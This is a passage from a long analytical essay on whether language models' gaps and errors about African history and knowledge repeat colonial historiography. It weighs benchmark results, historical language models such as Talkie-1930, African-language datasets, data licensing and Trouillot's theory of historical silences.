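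It answered 97.7% of the 642 questions on politics correctly, 95.8% of the 689 on culture and 26.0% of the 5,358 on official statistics. The politics and culture questions were mostly about well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so these scores are consistent with models' poor explanations of customs in the CAB-Igbo test. Because statistics made up four-fifths of the questions, the overall score was only 40.1%, ranging from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco.

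These scores are better evidence about online prominence than the US–UK comparison. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.8% on Guinea and 36.0% on Nigeria, although Nigeria has many times more people and is far more prominent online. A country's overall presence on the web is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows its statistics.

Models have trouble with statistics outside Africa too. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, an earlier test about American counties, in which the best scores were 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. Some of the difficulty with African statistics is therefore a general weakness with numbers. The three-country test suggests that performance also differs between countries, but the 54-country test cannot measure this difference because it has no matching questions about countries outside Africa.

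Government agencies collected the missing statistics, printed them in reports and put the reports online, often in English. A colonial historian who trusted only documents would have accepted such a report as evidence. If models lacked facts about Africa mainly because those facts were passed on by speech, they would do well on official records. They do not, so writing something down is not enough for a model to learn it.

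British and American agencies also publish their figures in tables. The PDF format that the researchers suspect can therefore explain the difference between countries only if journalists, Wikipedia editors and other writers repeat British and American figures in prose more often. Researchers could test this by comparing Nigerian statistics that newspapers have widely quoted with less-quoted ones from the same report.

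NaijaFacts provides little evidence about knowledge that people have kept only in speech, because every question needed a published answer. Models may answer questions about an unrecorded family history even less accurately than questions about a fertility rate, but a test with official answers cannot show this.

### Why another test blamed language

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion to NaijaFacts. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 questions to go with photographs of life in 12 countries, each in both English and an African language. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models that anyone can download.

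Tonja and colleagues compared the results with two control tests that require language ability but little knowledge of Africa. In one, models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other consists of translated exam questions. When the tests switched from English to African languages, Gemini's score fell by 13 points on the sentence test and 11 on the exam, but only 2 on the multiple-choice cultural questions. Scores for Qwen 7B, a small Chinese model, fell by 47, 38 and 18 points. Because the losses were larger on the control tests, the researchers concluded that language understanding was "the dominant limitation", though they acknowledged that models also lacked cultural knowledge.

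The comparison does not support that conclusion well. Each loss is the difference between a score in English and a score in an African language, so all of them, including those on cultural questions, are language effects. A measure of missing knowledge has to start with mistakes in English. Gemini chose the wrong answer to 21% of the cultural questions in English, and without options, it answered only 38% correctly. Some of these errors may have come from misreading the photographs, but errors in English were still much more common than the errors that switching languages added. For Gemini, the results of Afri-MCQA are therefore closer to those of NaijaFacts than the stated conclusions suggest.

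The questions in the two tests also differ. A model can often work out a cultural answer from a picture and four options, while NaijaFacts requires an exact figure with no options. Afolabi and colleagues argue that language has more effect on questions about everyday culture because models have learned much about it from the web, whereas they never learned most of the statistics. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but Gemini's 38% on open questions suggests that models have learned less about everyday culture than Afolabi and colleagues assume. The choice of models also matters, since most of those in Afri-MCQA were much smaller than the leading models in NaijaFacts, and small models tend to be weaker in African languages.

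If language were the main limitation, a model should answer cultural questions best in the languages it understands best. Tonja and colleagues found only weak relationships between language understanding and performance on cultural questions, most of them not statistically significant. When people checked answers to open questions, Gemini even seemed to do better in African languages than in English, as another Gemini model had with Igbo customs. A question in Igbo may make a model draw more on text by Igbo speakers, though neither study tested this explanation.

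The language effect was clearest in speech. When the researchers played recordings of the questions, the smaller models answered almost none of the open ones correctly in African languages. The Qwen models identified which of the 15 languages they were hearing only 2% to 4% of the time, worse than chance, while Gemini identified them almost perfectly. Scores on written questions can greatly overstate how useful a small model would be to the many Africans who use their first language mostly in conversation.

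## What changes when the sources change

If the choice of training text causes a model's errors about Africa, changing the text should change the errors. Researchers have trained models only on old books and newspapers, given existing models more African text, and recorded thousands of hours of African speech. Any of these could help identify the cause if little else changed at the same time, but usually something else does.

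### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A historical language model is trained only on text published before a chosen date. Most teams build them to study how people reasoned before they knew what came next, or to see whether a model can anticipate later inventions. They are useful here because their training text includes what was in print while colonial historians were at work and, in principle, none of the criticism that followed.

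Telling a modern chatbot to answer as if it were 1913 is much easier than training a model on period texts, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that this does not reliably remove later knowledge. It does not produce convincing period prose either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. It wrote less coherently than GPT-4o but reproduced the style of the period much better.

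Talkie-1930 was the largest historical model its developers knew of when they released it in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training data, which consists of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The developers chose that date because American copyright on works from 1930 had just expired. All of the text comes from scanned paper, and the software that reads scans makes many mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on the uncorrected text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

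The developers filtered out documents that mentioned later events, but some got through, and Talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version was first trained on example answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded its answers during further training. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. The version from before the chat tuning is therefore better for studying what the model learned from the old text.

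Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter with TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they accepted an example answer only if all its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from the old passage it was based on. Even so, the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals that library catalogues had dated by the year the series began.

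Economists at the University of Zurich named their Ranke-4B models after the historian Leopold von Ranke. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that they trained and tuned the models only on text from before each cut-off date. The Ranke model sizes in the table come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project with 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled |
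|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913 to 1946 | Not tested |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 98% from Harvard Library books | 1913 | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English print | 1930 | 34.5% |

The last column comes from a test in which Luo and colleagues asked models about events from Wikipedia's timelines. To score, a model had to give the right year and add something correct that was not in the question. The low scores matter for any test on Africa because a model that cannot date most of these famous events will probably leave out the Songhay empire too, even if its training text described it well. An omission is therefore evidence about the sources only if the same model does better on a comparable European subject.

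### Answers about race and empire

No published study seems to have tested Ranke-4B, Talkie or TypewriterLM on African history. The only evidence is scattered answers on related subjects. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked Talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. The answer was that it would not, and that black professors should teach only black pupils. Another user asked Talkie whether India would ever be free, and the answer was that India would certainly remain under British rule and that most of its people were content.

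Single answers like these show what a model can produce but not how often it gives each answer. Users who asked Talkie why the American Civil War was fought got opposite answers, one denying that slavery was the cause and one insisting that it was. Both opinions appeared in print before 1931, and the model can reproduce either. A fair test would ask each question many times and count how often each answer appears.

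Talkie's labelled date is also misleading. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested Talkie before its release asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When asked 70 times about its age, work and home, it mostly described itself as a man, often living in London and working as, for example, a physician, journalist or gentleman. The historian suspects that the Victorian manuals used in tuning made the chat version seem older than the text it first learned from. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found Talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. This matters for Africa because most of the colonial conquest had yet to happen in 1860, so a chatbot that answers as if it were 1860 is a poor guide to what Newton's generation thought.

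The closest thing to a published test on empire uses even older text. For *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. Most were British, and 37% were parliamentary or legal. The researchers plotted fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire on a map that places words close together if the model represents them similarly. "Progress" was near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a version of BERT, a model trained on modern text, it was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

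A historian of the British Empire would expect this result, but the dates of the texts may not be the only reason. BERT has a different design, and its training text did not consist largely of the papers of a parliament that governed colonies. Maps of this kind can also distort distances, so similarity scores for each pair of words would be stronger evidence.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian also counted place names. The ten most common included India and Egypt, but nowhere south of the Sahara. The counts look incomplete, however, because they put London at only 148,223 mentions in 16 billion words, less than half as many as the year 1851. The model is also too weak for questions of fact. When Luo and colleagues tested it on 394 questions about events before its cut-off, it did not fully answer any of them.

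### Separating old sources from other differences

For a better comparison, Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of English web text. The twin did better on average, though the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap.

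A historian could download both models for free, give each the opening "The walls of the Zimbabwe ruins in Rhodesia are the work of" several hundred times, and count how many continuations name Phoenicians, Arabs or Africans. Randall-MacIver's evidence for African builders and Hall's reply to it were both in print before 1913, so a historical model could give either answer, and the counts would show which had more influence. If Talkie named Phoenicians far more often than its twin did, the models' design and amount of training could not explain the difference.

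The cause would then be something in the text, though not necessarily its age. In the notes published with the code, talkie-lm warns that the two collections also differ greatly in subject matter. They differ in scanning errors and in who could publish, too. Yakura and colleagues conclude that no available model differs from a historical one in its cut-off alone.

Comparing two Ranke-4B models would come closer, because the same team built both at the same size. But even the latest cut-off, 1946, is before Dike's doctorate and Vansina's handbook, so the comparison could not show how much later historians' work changed what models learn. *Wieszcz-XIX* also mentions ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, but the first phase of UNESCO's *General History* was over by 1999. Researchers would need models with cut-offs around 1950 and 1990, and most books from those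 years are still under copyright.

### Surviving archives and past populations

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that it is a mistake to use historical models as stand-ins for people who can no longer answer a survey, as some researchers hope to do. The models reflect surviving texts, and what survives depends on who could write, which kinds of writing people printed and what libraries kept. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" to separate claims about texts, discourse and populations, which need progressively more support.

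If a model with a 1913 cut-off usually described the Asante as warlike, that would be fairly good evidence about the books in its training corpus. Together with information about who published on the Gold Coast, it might support a claim about how British authors wrote. It would be weak evidence of what most British people thought, since few of them wrote books, and almost no evidence of how the Asante saw themselves. Reindorf's history of the Gold Coast and Asante was in print by then, but it would be only one of a great many books in the corpus.

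The developers mostly acknowledge these limits. Luo and colleagues write that their corpus centres on the United States and Britain and leaves out other English-speaking regions and other languages. Levine and colleagues used mainly English because they could check documents only in a language they knew well, and they call adding other languages a high priority. At a workshop organised by the Zurich team, a researcher named Ahmad warned that such models could reproduce colonial hierarchies because records have survived and been digitised unequally.

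Polay and colleagues are less forgiving, arguing that Talkie's developers took whatever text was easy to obtain. They contrast this with historians who have reconstructed Indigenous histories from oral traditions and the margins of colonial documents. The criticism of the corpus is fair. Scanning more printed text would add other perspectives, but not those of people whose words nobody wrote down.

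They also want safeguards against bigoted answers, but Grigorian and Yaghoobian would regard such safeguards as falsifying the record. Both positions are reasonable for different users. A historian studying racism needs the unfiltered model, while a schoolchild who asks a chatbot "from 1930" about Africans needs to know whose opinions the chatbot is repeating. Polay and colleagues suggest a warning that the answer gives a narrow view of the past, which would serve the child better than the current label, "potentially inappropriate".

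Historical models can therefore show that colonial-era text produces colonial-era answers, which few people would doubt. They cannot show whether more African text would improve today's models' knowledge of Africa, which researchers can test only by adding such text.

### Adding African text

Continued pretraining, or training an existing model further on new text, lets researchers compare the same model before and after. Any difference may reflect both the new text and the extra training. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a second copy for just as long on other text.

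In 2026 Hao Yu and colleagues released AfriqueLLM, a family of models made by further training versions of the open models Llama, Gemma and Qwen on about 26 billion tokens to improve them in 20 African languages. The mixture of training text affected the results most, and adding mathematics, computer code and machine-translated text helped. The choice of starting model also mattered, but models that were already good in many languages did not always improve the most.

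This is a sensible way to improve a model's command of a language, but it changes the sources less than one would expect from the number of tokens. Mathematics and code contain no African history, and text translated from English adds no local knowledge. The method may therefore reduce the language effect without changing the knowledge effect.

AfriqueQwen 14B, a member of this family, could explain very few Igbo customs in the CAB-Igbo test, so adaptation clearly did not make it an expert. To find out whether adaptation helped at all, researchers would need to give the original Qwen the same questions and have the same linguist grade the answers.

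N-ATLaS, which the Nigerian government and the company Awarri released in 2025, was a smaller intervention. The developers tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on roughly 400 million tokens of instructions and answers in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. This kind of training mainly affects how a model responds. N-ATLaS could become much better at following requests in Hausa without learning anything new about the history of Kano.

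Other developers have trained models from scratch, which removes the influence of an earlier English corpus. Kelechi Ogueji and colleagues trained AfriBERTa in 2021 on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages. In several of these languages, it did better than much larger multilingual models at finding names in a sentence and sorting news by topic. A model can therefore learn a good deal about these languages from a small amount of text. But AfriBERTa was not built to answer questions, and less than a gigabyte of text, much of it news, cannot contain much history.

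Facts are harder to add to a model than language skills. In 2023 Oded Ovadia and colleagues found that models had trouble learning new facts from further training on a text. They learned more when the training text repeated each fact in many different wordings, and supplying a relevant passage with the question worked better still. This fits the evidence from NaijaFacts that a statistic can be online and still be missing from a model's answers. Adding one good history of the Mossi to a corpus might therefore teach a model little unless other people discussed, summarised and disputed it.

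A clean experiment would train four copies of one model: the first on English text about African history, the second on Yoruba text about unrelated subjects, the third on both, and the fourth on an equal amount of unrelated English text. Researchers could then ask all four the same historical questions in English and Yoruba. If the first copy improved in both languages, the main problem was missing knowledge. If the second improved only in Yoruba, the model had already learned the facts but could not use them in that language.

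### Recordings of African speech

Speech is the obvious source of knowledge that nobody has written down, and far more recorded speech is now available for training. African Next Voices, which received $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including Kikuyu, Dholuo, Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu and Tshivenda. Much of the speech is about farming, health and education, because the organisers wanted to support services in those areas.

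Google and several African institutions released another collection, WAXAL, in February 2026. At its release, it covered 21 languages and had about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech from people describing pictures in their own words. It also had more than 180 hours of scripted speech, which developers use to create artificial voices.

Little of this recorded speech is likely to be oral tradition. A woman who describes a photograph of a market supplies pronunciation, grammar and everyday vocabulary, but she has no reason to explain how the town was founded or who told her. A person who reads a script aloud supplies only pronunciation, since the words were already written. These collections change the form of the training data much more than the historical knowledge in it.

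These speech datasets are also small compared with written corpora. At 150 words a minute, 9,000 hours of speech would contain about 80 million words, around 1% of the AfirkaLLM text collection. Their main value for history may be indirect. Software trained on everyday Dholuo could help an archive transcribe decades-old taped interviews with Dholuo-speaking elders.

How developers process speech also affects what survives. Cunningham and colleagues consider the choice and labelling of recordings the most important language policy decision in speech recognition. They list clean-up rules that delete honorifics from transcripts as one sign of such a policy. Deleting honorifics would make little difference to a weather report, but in a praise poem they may be the evidence of who outranked whom.

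### Oral tradition as training data

Collecting oral traditions directly would put more historical knowledge into a corpus, but it would also create problems that recordings of market scenes do not. For example, a single version may become fixed. A model trained mostly on Niane's printed text of the Sundiata epic would give that version to anyone who asked, including people from families whose griots tell a different one. Collectors could reduce this risk by recording several versions and keeping each narrator's name, teacher and place with the recording. Training does not reliably keep these details attached to each version, so the model would also need to look up the original records when it answers.

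A model's answers may also feed back into a community's oral tradition. This feedback would be much harder to trace than the feedback from printed books that Henige found at Elmina, because chatbot answers vary between users and usually nobody else keeps a copy. If a student asks a chatbot about her clan and repeats the answer at a funeral, a historian who records the speech twenty years later may be unable to find out where the answer came from.

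There is some evidence that talking to a model can change what people think about the past. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to chat with either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5, and then try to predict whether it would judge various situations good or bad. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own, and this belief weakened more among those who had used Talkie. This evidence is indirect because the experiment was about morality in general, not family history. People may defend a story they learned from a grandmother more firmly than a vague opinion about 1930.

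Historians can prepare for feedback by recording traditions now and keeping dated copies out of training data. Later researchers could compare new accounts with old ones, as Henige did with king lists. They could also ask narrators whether they have discussed the subject with a chatbot, much as Vansina asked his narrators who had taught them.

The most serious problem concerns knowledge that people deliberately restrict, such as the epic that the griots of Kela let no one record. A narrator's signed consent may not be enough, because the knowledge may belong to a lineage or a religious group. Consent is also hard to withdraw. An archive can remove a recording from its website, but nobody can reliably remove what a model has learned from it once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

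### Who may use the data

African researchers have designed licences to give communities more control and a share of the benefits. The Esethu framework, which Jenalea Rajab and colleagues proposed in 2025, includes a licence that favours African users. Outside companies pay for commercial use, and the money funds more datasets. The first collection under the licence consists of recordings of Xhosa speakers reading aloud, so it too contains little oral tradition.

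The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), whose Igbo name means raising up the community, comes from the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria. Users in African and other developing countries can use the data on generous terms, while those in richer countries must agree to give something back. An ordinary open licence gives a student in Nsukka and a company in California the same legal rights, although the company has far more money and computing power to use them.

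Critics object that such restrictions can slow the inclusion of African languages. A company that trains on thousands of datasets may skip one that requires negotiation, and a volunteer may be unable to combine two collections with conflicting terms. Licences whose terms depend on the user's location also don't meet the usual definition of open data, so projects that accept only open material may reject data released under them. WAXAL avoids these difficulties by letting almost anyone reuse its recordings, including commercially, as long as they give credit, while the African partners keep ownership of what they collected.

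The objection is strongest for everyday speech. A description of a market contains few secrets, and a speaker of Dholuo benefits if many companies build tools for the language. Without payment, the people who did the recording may still get nothing from products that depend on their work. A fee at the time of recording could solve much of this problem without limiting later use.

Restricted traditions need stronger protection than any of these licences can provide. Copyright normally covers a particular recording or transcript and leaves others free to retell the story in different words. A licence also has no effect on people who ignore it unless somebody can afford to sue them. If a community does not want outsiders to hear a tradition, the only safe course is to keep the recording out of public datasets, even though models will then have less information about that community's past.

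## Whether the comparison with colonial historiography holds

The griots of Kela keep their epic out of language models by refusing to let anyone record it. A. P. Newton's rule that history begins with writing kept such epics out of histories. The gaps look alike, but the griots withhold the epic because they value it, while Newton did not think oral accounts were history at all. A claim that language models repeat colonial historiography therefore has to compare causes as well as gaps. It rests on five premises:

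1. Colonial historians admitted mainly written sources, most of them European.
2. This selection produced characteristic errors about Africa.
3. Developers also train models mainly on written text, and on whatever text is easy to obtain.
4. Models make the same kinds of errors.
5. The selection of text causes those errors.

If all five are true, colonial historiography is a precedent for how language models represent Africa, and historians' experience of correcting it should help developers. If the selection of text does not cause the errors, the two only resemble each other.

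### Judging the premises

Colonial historians did rely mostly on European documents, though their practice varied. Delafosse also used local traditions and Arabic texts, while others ignored the histories by Johnson and Reindorf, even though both wrote in English.

Colonial historians' choice of sources explains what they left out better than what they made up. They had no document naming a Phoenician builder of Great Zimbabwe, so they drew the idea from racial theory. Source selection therefore caused only some of the errors in colonial histories, and the comparison with language models can extend only to those errors.

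Training corpora consist mainly of writing, so they exclude oral traditions that nobody has transcribed. But a Kuba tradition that Vansina heard in the 1950s and later published is text, and a crawler can collect it as easily as a governor's dispatch. Newton's rule excluded all oral traditions, including transcribed ones, because he accepted no evidence that came from a society without writing.

Corpora can also reflect libraries' past choices, because developers can't train on texts that no library kept. Harris (2025), in *AI and African Literary Studies*, notes that colonial libraries gave priority to works in European languages, and that much African writing of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries appeared in newspapers and pamphlets.

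The evidence that models make the same kinds of errors as colonial historians is weaker. Models make many false claims about Igbo customs, but in English the most common error was making things up. They do worse on sub-Saharan African history than on European history, but three of the four models compared did even worse on Oceania. The clearest pattern specific to Africa, an emphasis on the economy in descriptions of cities, was found in a model that was already becoming outdated in 2022. No published study seems to have tested for the two most distinctive colonial errors, crediting African achievements to outsiders and treating African societies as unchanging.

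The exclusion of speech cannot fully explain models' errors either, because in NaijaFacts they missed official statistics that were already online in English. How often a fact is repeated probably matters more than whether anyone has written it down. Selecting facts by repetition is a different kind of source selection from the colonial kind, since a historian like Newton would have accepted a fact from a single document. Comparing historical language models with modern ones cannot settle the matter, because they differ in much besides their sources.

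The argument is therefore most plausible for omissions, and it has little support for the errors that made colonial historiography notorious.

### Where silences enter

*Silencing the Past* (1995), by the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, allows a more detailed comparison. Trouillot used "silences" to mean gaps left by the way people produce a history. His main example was the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. He argued that Western historians had largely silenced it, and that contemporaries had found it unthinkable even as it happened. Silences can enter at four moments, each of which has a rough equivalent in building and using a model.

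| Moment | In a written history | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | A clerk records a land dispute but not what the losing side said | Someone puts an account online, or nobody does |
| Making archives | An archivist keeps and indexes some of the papers | Crawlers collect pages, and software labels and filters them |
| Making narratives | A historian chooses documents and writes an account | Training adjusts the model, which then answers questions |
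| Final significance | Schools, films and monuments treat some accounts as important | Users repeat some answers, and developers decide which errors to test for |

The comparison holds well for the making of sources, except when the sources lack information. Trouillot counted living brains and buildings, as well as texts, among the things history begins with. A historian who finds nothing in the documents can return to people or buildings, as Randall-MacIver did when he dug under the floors at Great Zimbabwe. Developers can pay for new recordings, but pretraining itself has no step for finding what the text leaves out.

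The best archival comparison for a language label is an index. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) studied about 10,000 wills from the Dutch East India Company, mostly from the eighteenth century, which Dutch archivists indexed in the nineteenth. Many married couples had made joint wills, but the index named only the European men. It left out their wives and the local and enslaved people who appear in the wills as heirs, creditors, housemates or property. Luthra and colleagues published nearly 70,000 annotations to help software find the people the index left out.

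Archivists could repair this silence because the wills had survived. Developers can likewise recover a Luganda page that Common Crawl stored under the wrong label, but they cannot recover a page that went offline before any crawler visited it.

The comparison is weakest for the making of narratives. A historian picks out particular documents, while pretraining blends all of them, so common claims tend to crowd out rare ones. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, names this effect after the softmax function, which turns a model's score *z* for each possible next token into a probability:

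*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*).

Softmax by itself can preserve a minority account. A model that had learned the dates in the 25 versions of the Gogo famine story in proportion could still give the old chief's date 4% of the time. But developers can make answers more predictable by dividing the scores by a "temperature" below 1 before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 24 to 1 against the chief's date become 24² to 1, or 576 to 1, and the date appears in fewer than 0.2% of answers. Murdock dismissed oral traditions because of an opinion he held about them, whereas a lower temperature can make a minority account disappear without anyone having judged it.

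Chatbots that search for documents before answering work more like historians. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2025) discusses assistants that use an archive's indexes to answer questions about the past directly. Such a tool can also repeat the omissions of old indexes. If it searched the Dutch wills only through the nineteenth-century index, it would find the European men and miss nearly everyone else.

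In the last of Trouillot's moments, when people decide the final significance of events, what they think is important matters more than the number of documents. One of his chapters is about a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom historians had forgotten. Trouillot wrote it by rearranging evidence already in the sources he studied, and more text would not have produced it.

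In a corpus, though, scholars' judgements about importance affect how much text there is on each subject. Harris searched a large bibliography of literary scholarship and found about 5,050 works on Chinua Achebe, who wrote in English, and 92 on Mazisi Kunene, who wrote in Zulu. Some of this difference surely also reflects Achebe's popularity with African readers. But a model trained on the scholarship would learn far more about Achebe even if its developers had no view on either writer.

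Trouillot described the four moments as conceptual tools that overlap in practice. They would fit a history of Norway just as well, so their rough fit with language models does not show that the models are colonial. They are more useful for choosing a remedy, because an unrecorded tradition, a mislabelled page and a forgotten colonel each need a different one.

### Convenience in place of doctrine

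Newton openly stated and taught his rule, but AI developers have no comparable doctrine. No major developer argues that people who don't have websites have no history. Developers use web text because it is cheap and plentiful.

It is debatable how much developers' motives matter. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who argues that people once deepened racial inequality more openly, and that designers now perpetuate it because they do not think carefully about racism. Trouillot also thought that historians' declared politics had little influence on how power worked in their profession. The developer's motive may make no difference to a Gogo elder whose account is missing.

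This difference in motive affects how easily the gap can be closed. Historians who believed in Newton's rule had a reason to reject a transcribed tradition, but developers who choose data for convenience do not, and Common Crawl has asked speakers of neglected languages to send it web addresses. Convenience will continue to favour English, however, because good recordings and transcripts will always cost more than another billion English pages.

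Racial theory is a bigger difference, because it led historians to make errors in a particular direction. Under the Hamitic hypothesis, they consistently credited supposed white migrants with the achievements of black Africans. If the main problem for models is a lack of sources, they should instead do poorly on every region with few documents online, as the results for Oceania roughly suggest. Models may still have absorbed racial assumptions from their training text, but the short stories that McKenna and Tshuma collected are only weak evidence of this.

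Modern corpora also contain the work that refuted colonial historians, so a current chatbot has been trained on Trevor-Roper's critics as well as on Trevor-Roper. Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately withheld this advantage from their nineteenth-century model so that it could not have any knowledge of the present.

Money partly determines how much of this later scholarship reaches the models. Harris reports that Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, licensed material to Microsoft for $10 million in 2024. Most African university presses publish too little to interest a company that wants large quantities of text. The refutations that models learn are therefore more likely to come from British and American publishers, even when African historians wrote them.

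Finally, researchers can question a model thousands of times, change its training and question it again, which nobody could do with a historian such as Newton. A model's mistakes should therefore be much easier to find and correct than a historical school's, but someone has to repeat the tests on each new model, and companies replace their models so often that a correction may not last. Readers who doubt Seligman's *Races of Africa* can also look up reviews of it, but usually only the person who asked a chatbot a question sees the answer, so there are no reviews to consult.

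### One indisputable answer

The closest modern equivalent of the written-source rule may be in how companies test models rather than how they train them. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have "a single, indisputable answer". *Whose Facts Count?*, a September 2026 audit, scored every question from 0 to 2 on six kinds of cultural narrowness.

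The audit's most telling example is a set of 117 questions, all written by one contributor, asking when Colombian municipalities were founded. They make up about one in every 37 questions in the test. The audit's researchers object that the answers come from Spanish colonial records and leave out the Indigenous history of the same places. The answers may well be correct, because the founding of a municipality is an administrative event. But a model could answer all 117 correctly and still be unable to answer questions about who lived there before.

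The audit's main finding is much less convincing. According to its abstract, every question "requires English-language archival verification". Yet every question scored 1 for this, which the rubric defines as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". No question got a 2, the score for questions that only English archives could answer. The researchers also gave a 1 to each of 600 conversations from a chatbot comparison site, although almost a quarter of these were not in English and none came with an official answer. Because the score was the same for both sets, it reveals little about SimpleQA in particular.

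The scores for oral knowledge are no better. A score of 0 means that oral tradition could supply the answer, and 87.1% of the questions received it. This is hard to believe for a test with hundreds of questions about science, television and video games. A simple program did the first round of scoring, and when GPT-5.6 applied the same rubric to 52 questions, the two agreed on this measure only 25% of the time. The sources attached to the questions are stronger evidence. About 99% of the web addresses lead to pages in English, and an encyclopedia is the main source for 72.8% of the questions.

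A rule that each question must have one answer can have an effect like Newton's, even if it doesn't mention Africa. It would allow a question about the year the Portuguese began building their fort at Elmina, which is documented as 1482, but exclude one about the year Shyaam became king of the Kuba, for which estimates range from about 1625 to 1632. The rule favours events that somebody dated in writing at the time, which for much of precolonial Africa are mostly events involving Europeans or Muslim scholars.

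OpenAI's rule, however, differs from Newton's in two important ways. First, OpenAI chose questions with one answer because they are easy to grade, and the rule also excludes disputed events in European history. Second, the rule selects test questions, not training text, so it affects what models learn only if developers try to raise their scores on the test. A fairer test could accept any date within a range and ask what evidence supports it, though grading would take longer.

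### Whether to call it colonial

Several scholars go beyond comparing errors and call the AI industry itself colonial. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argued that Western technology companies resemble colonial powers because they seek control over Africa's infrastructure and public debate, although they are led by corporate rather than state interests and do not use physical force. Birhane cited Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Facebook presented the project as humanitarian, which Birhane thought echoed old colonial claims to know what Africans needed. Birhane objected to the business model rather than to AI in general, and praised a Kenyan researcher's software for detecting disease in cassava plants.

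Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google's AI company DeepMind, preferred the term "coloniality", meaning the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. The term suits language models better than "colonialism" because old inequalities can continue without anyone intending them to. But it is so broad that it could cover almost any inequality between Europe and its former colonies. Mohamed and colleagues warned against reducing people's lives to a contest between the West and the rest.

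*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) offers a narrower definition that is easier to test. It describes colonialism as a combination of domination, exploitation and the imposition of a culture. Training corpora partly fit the description of cultural imposition, since models sometimes apply Western assumptions to Igbo life. They fit exploitation if companies profit from African writing without paying for it. Domination, which Mollema defines as obstructing a group's self-determination, is harder to find in a corpus. African developers remain free to build their own models, although they have far less money to do it.

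Most of these arguments are about ownership and profit, unlike the complaint against colonial historians. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, Nick Couldry, who co-wrote a book on data and colonialism, calls taking people's data a "deeply colonial act". His objection is that companies take too much, whereas Newton is criticised for admitting too little evidence. Adding thousands of African websites to a corpus without permission would lessen the second problem and make the first one worse.

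Even the facts about exploitation can be mixed. University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) calls big technology companies "technological empires", but it describes data work in Kenya as neither pure exploitation nor pure benevolence, because the workers need both better protection and the income.

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to this way of talking, though not with AI in mind. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he argues that scholars too readily attribute whatever they find in a former colony to colonialism, and so discount what Africans have chosen for themselves. He asks them to show exactly how colonialism contributed in each case and why it explains more than the alternatives. For example, Wole Soyinka chose to write in English, and D. O. Fágúnwà chose Yoruba even while working for the colonial authorities.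 Táíwò says neither choice should count as an effect of colonial rule without further evidence.

His test gives different results for different gaps in the training text. The shortage of Nambya text passes at least in part, because a colonial government's adviser recommended against publishing books in the language. The shortage of Amharic text mostly fails, because Italy occupied Ethiopia for only five years. The result for Yoruba is less clear. In Times Higher Education's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, Táíwò said that Africans returning from abroad led the new Christian missions to West Africa in the early nineteenth century. One was Samuel Ajayi Crowther, a Yoruba man freed from a slave ship. He published a Yoruba vocabulary in 1843, before Britain ruled any Yoruba territory, so it would be misleading to call the book a product of colonial rule.

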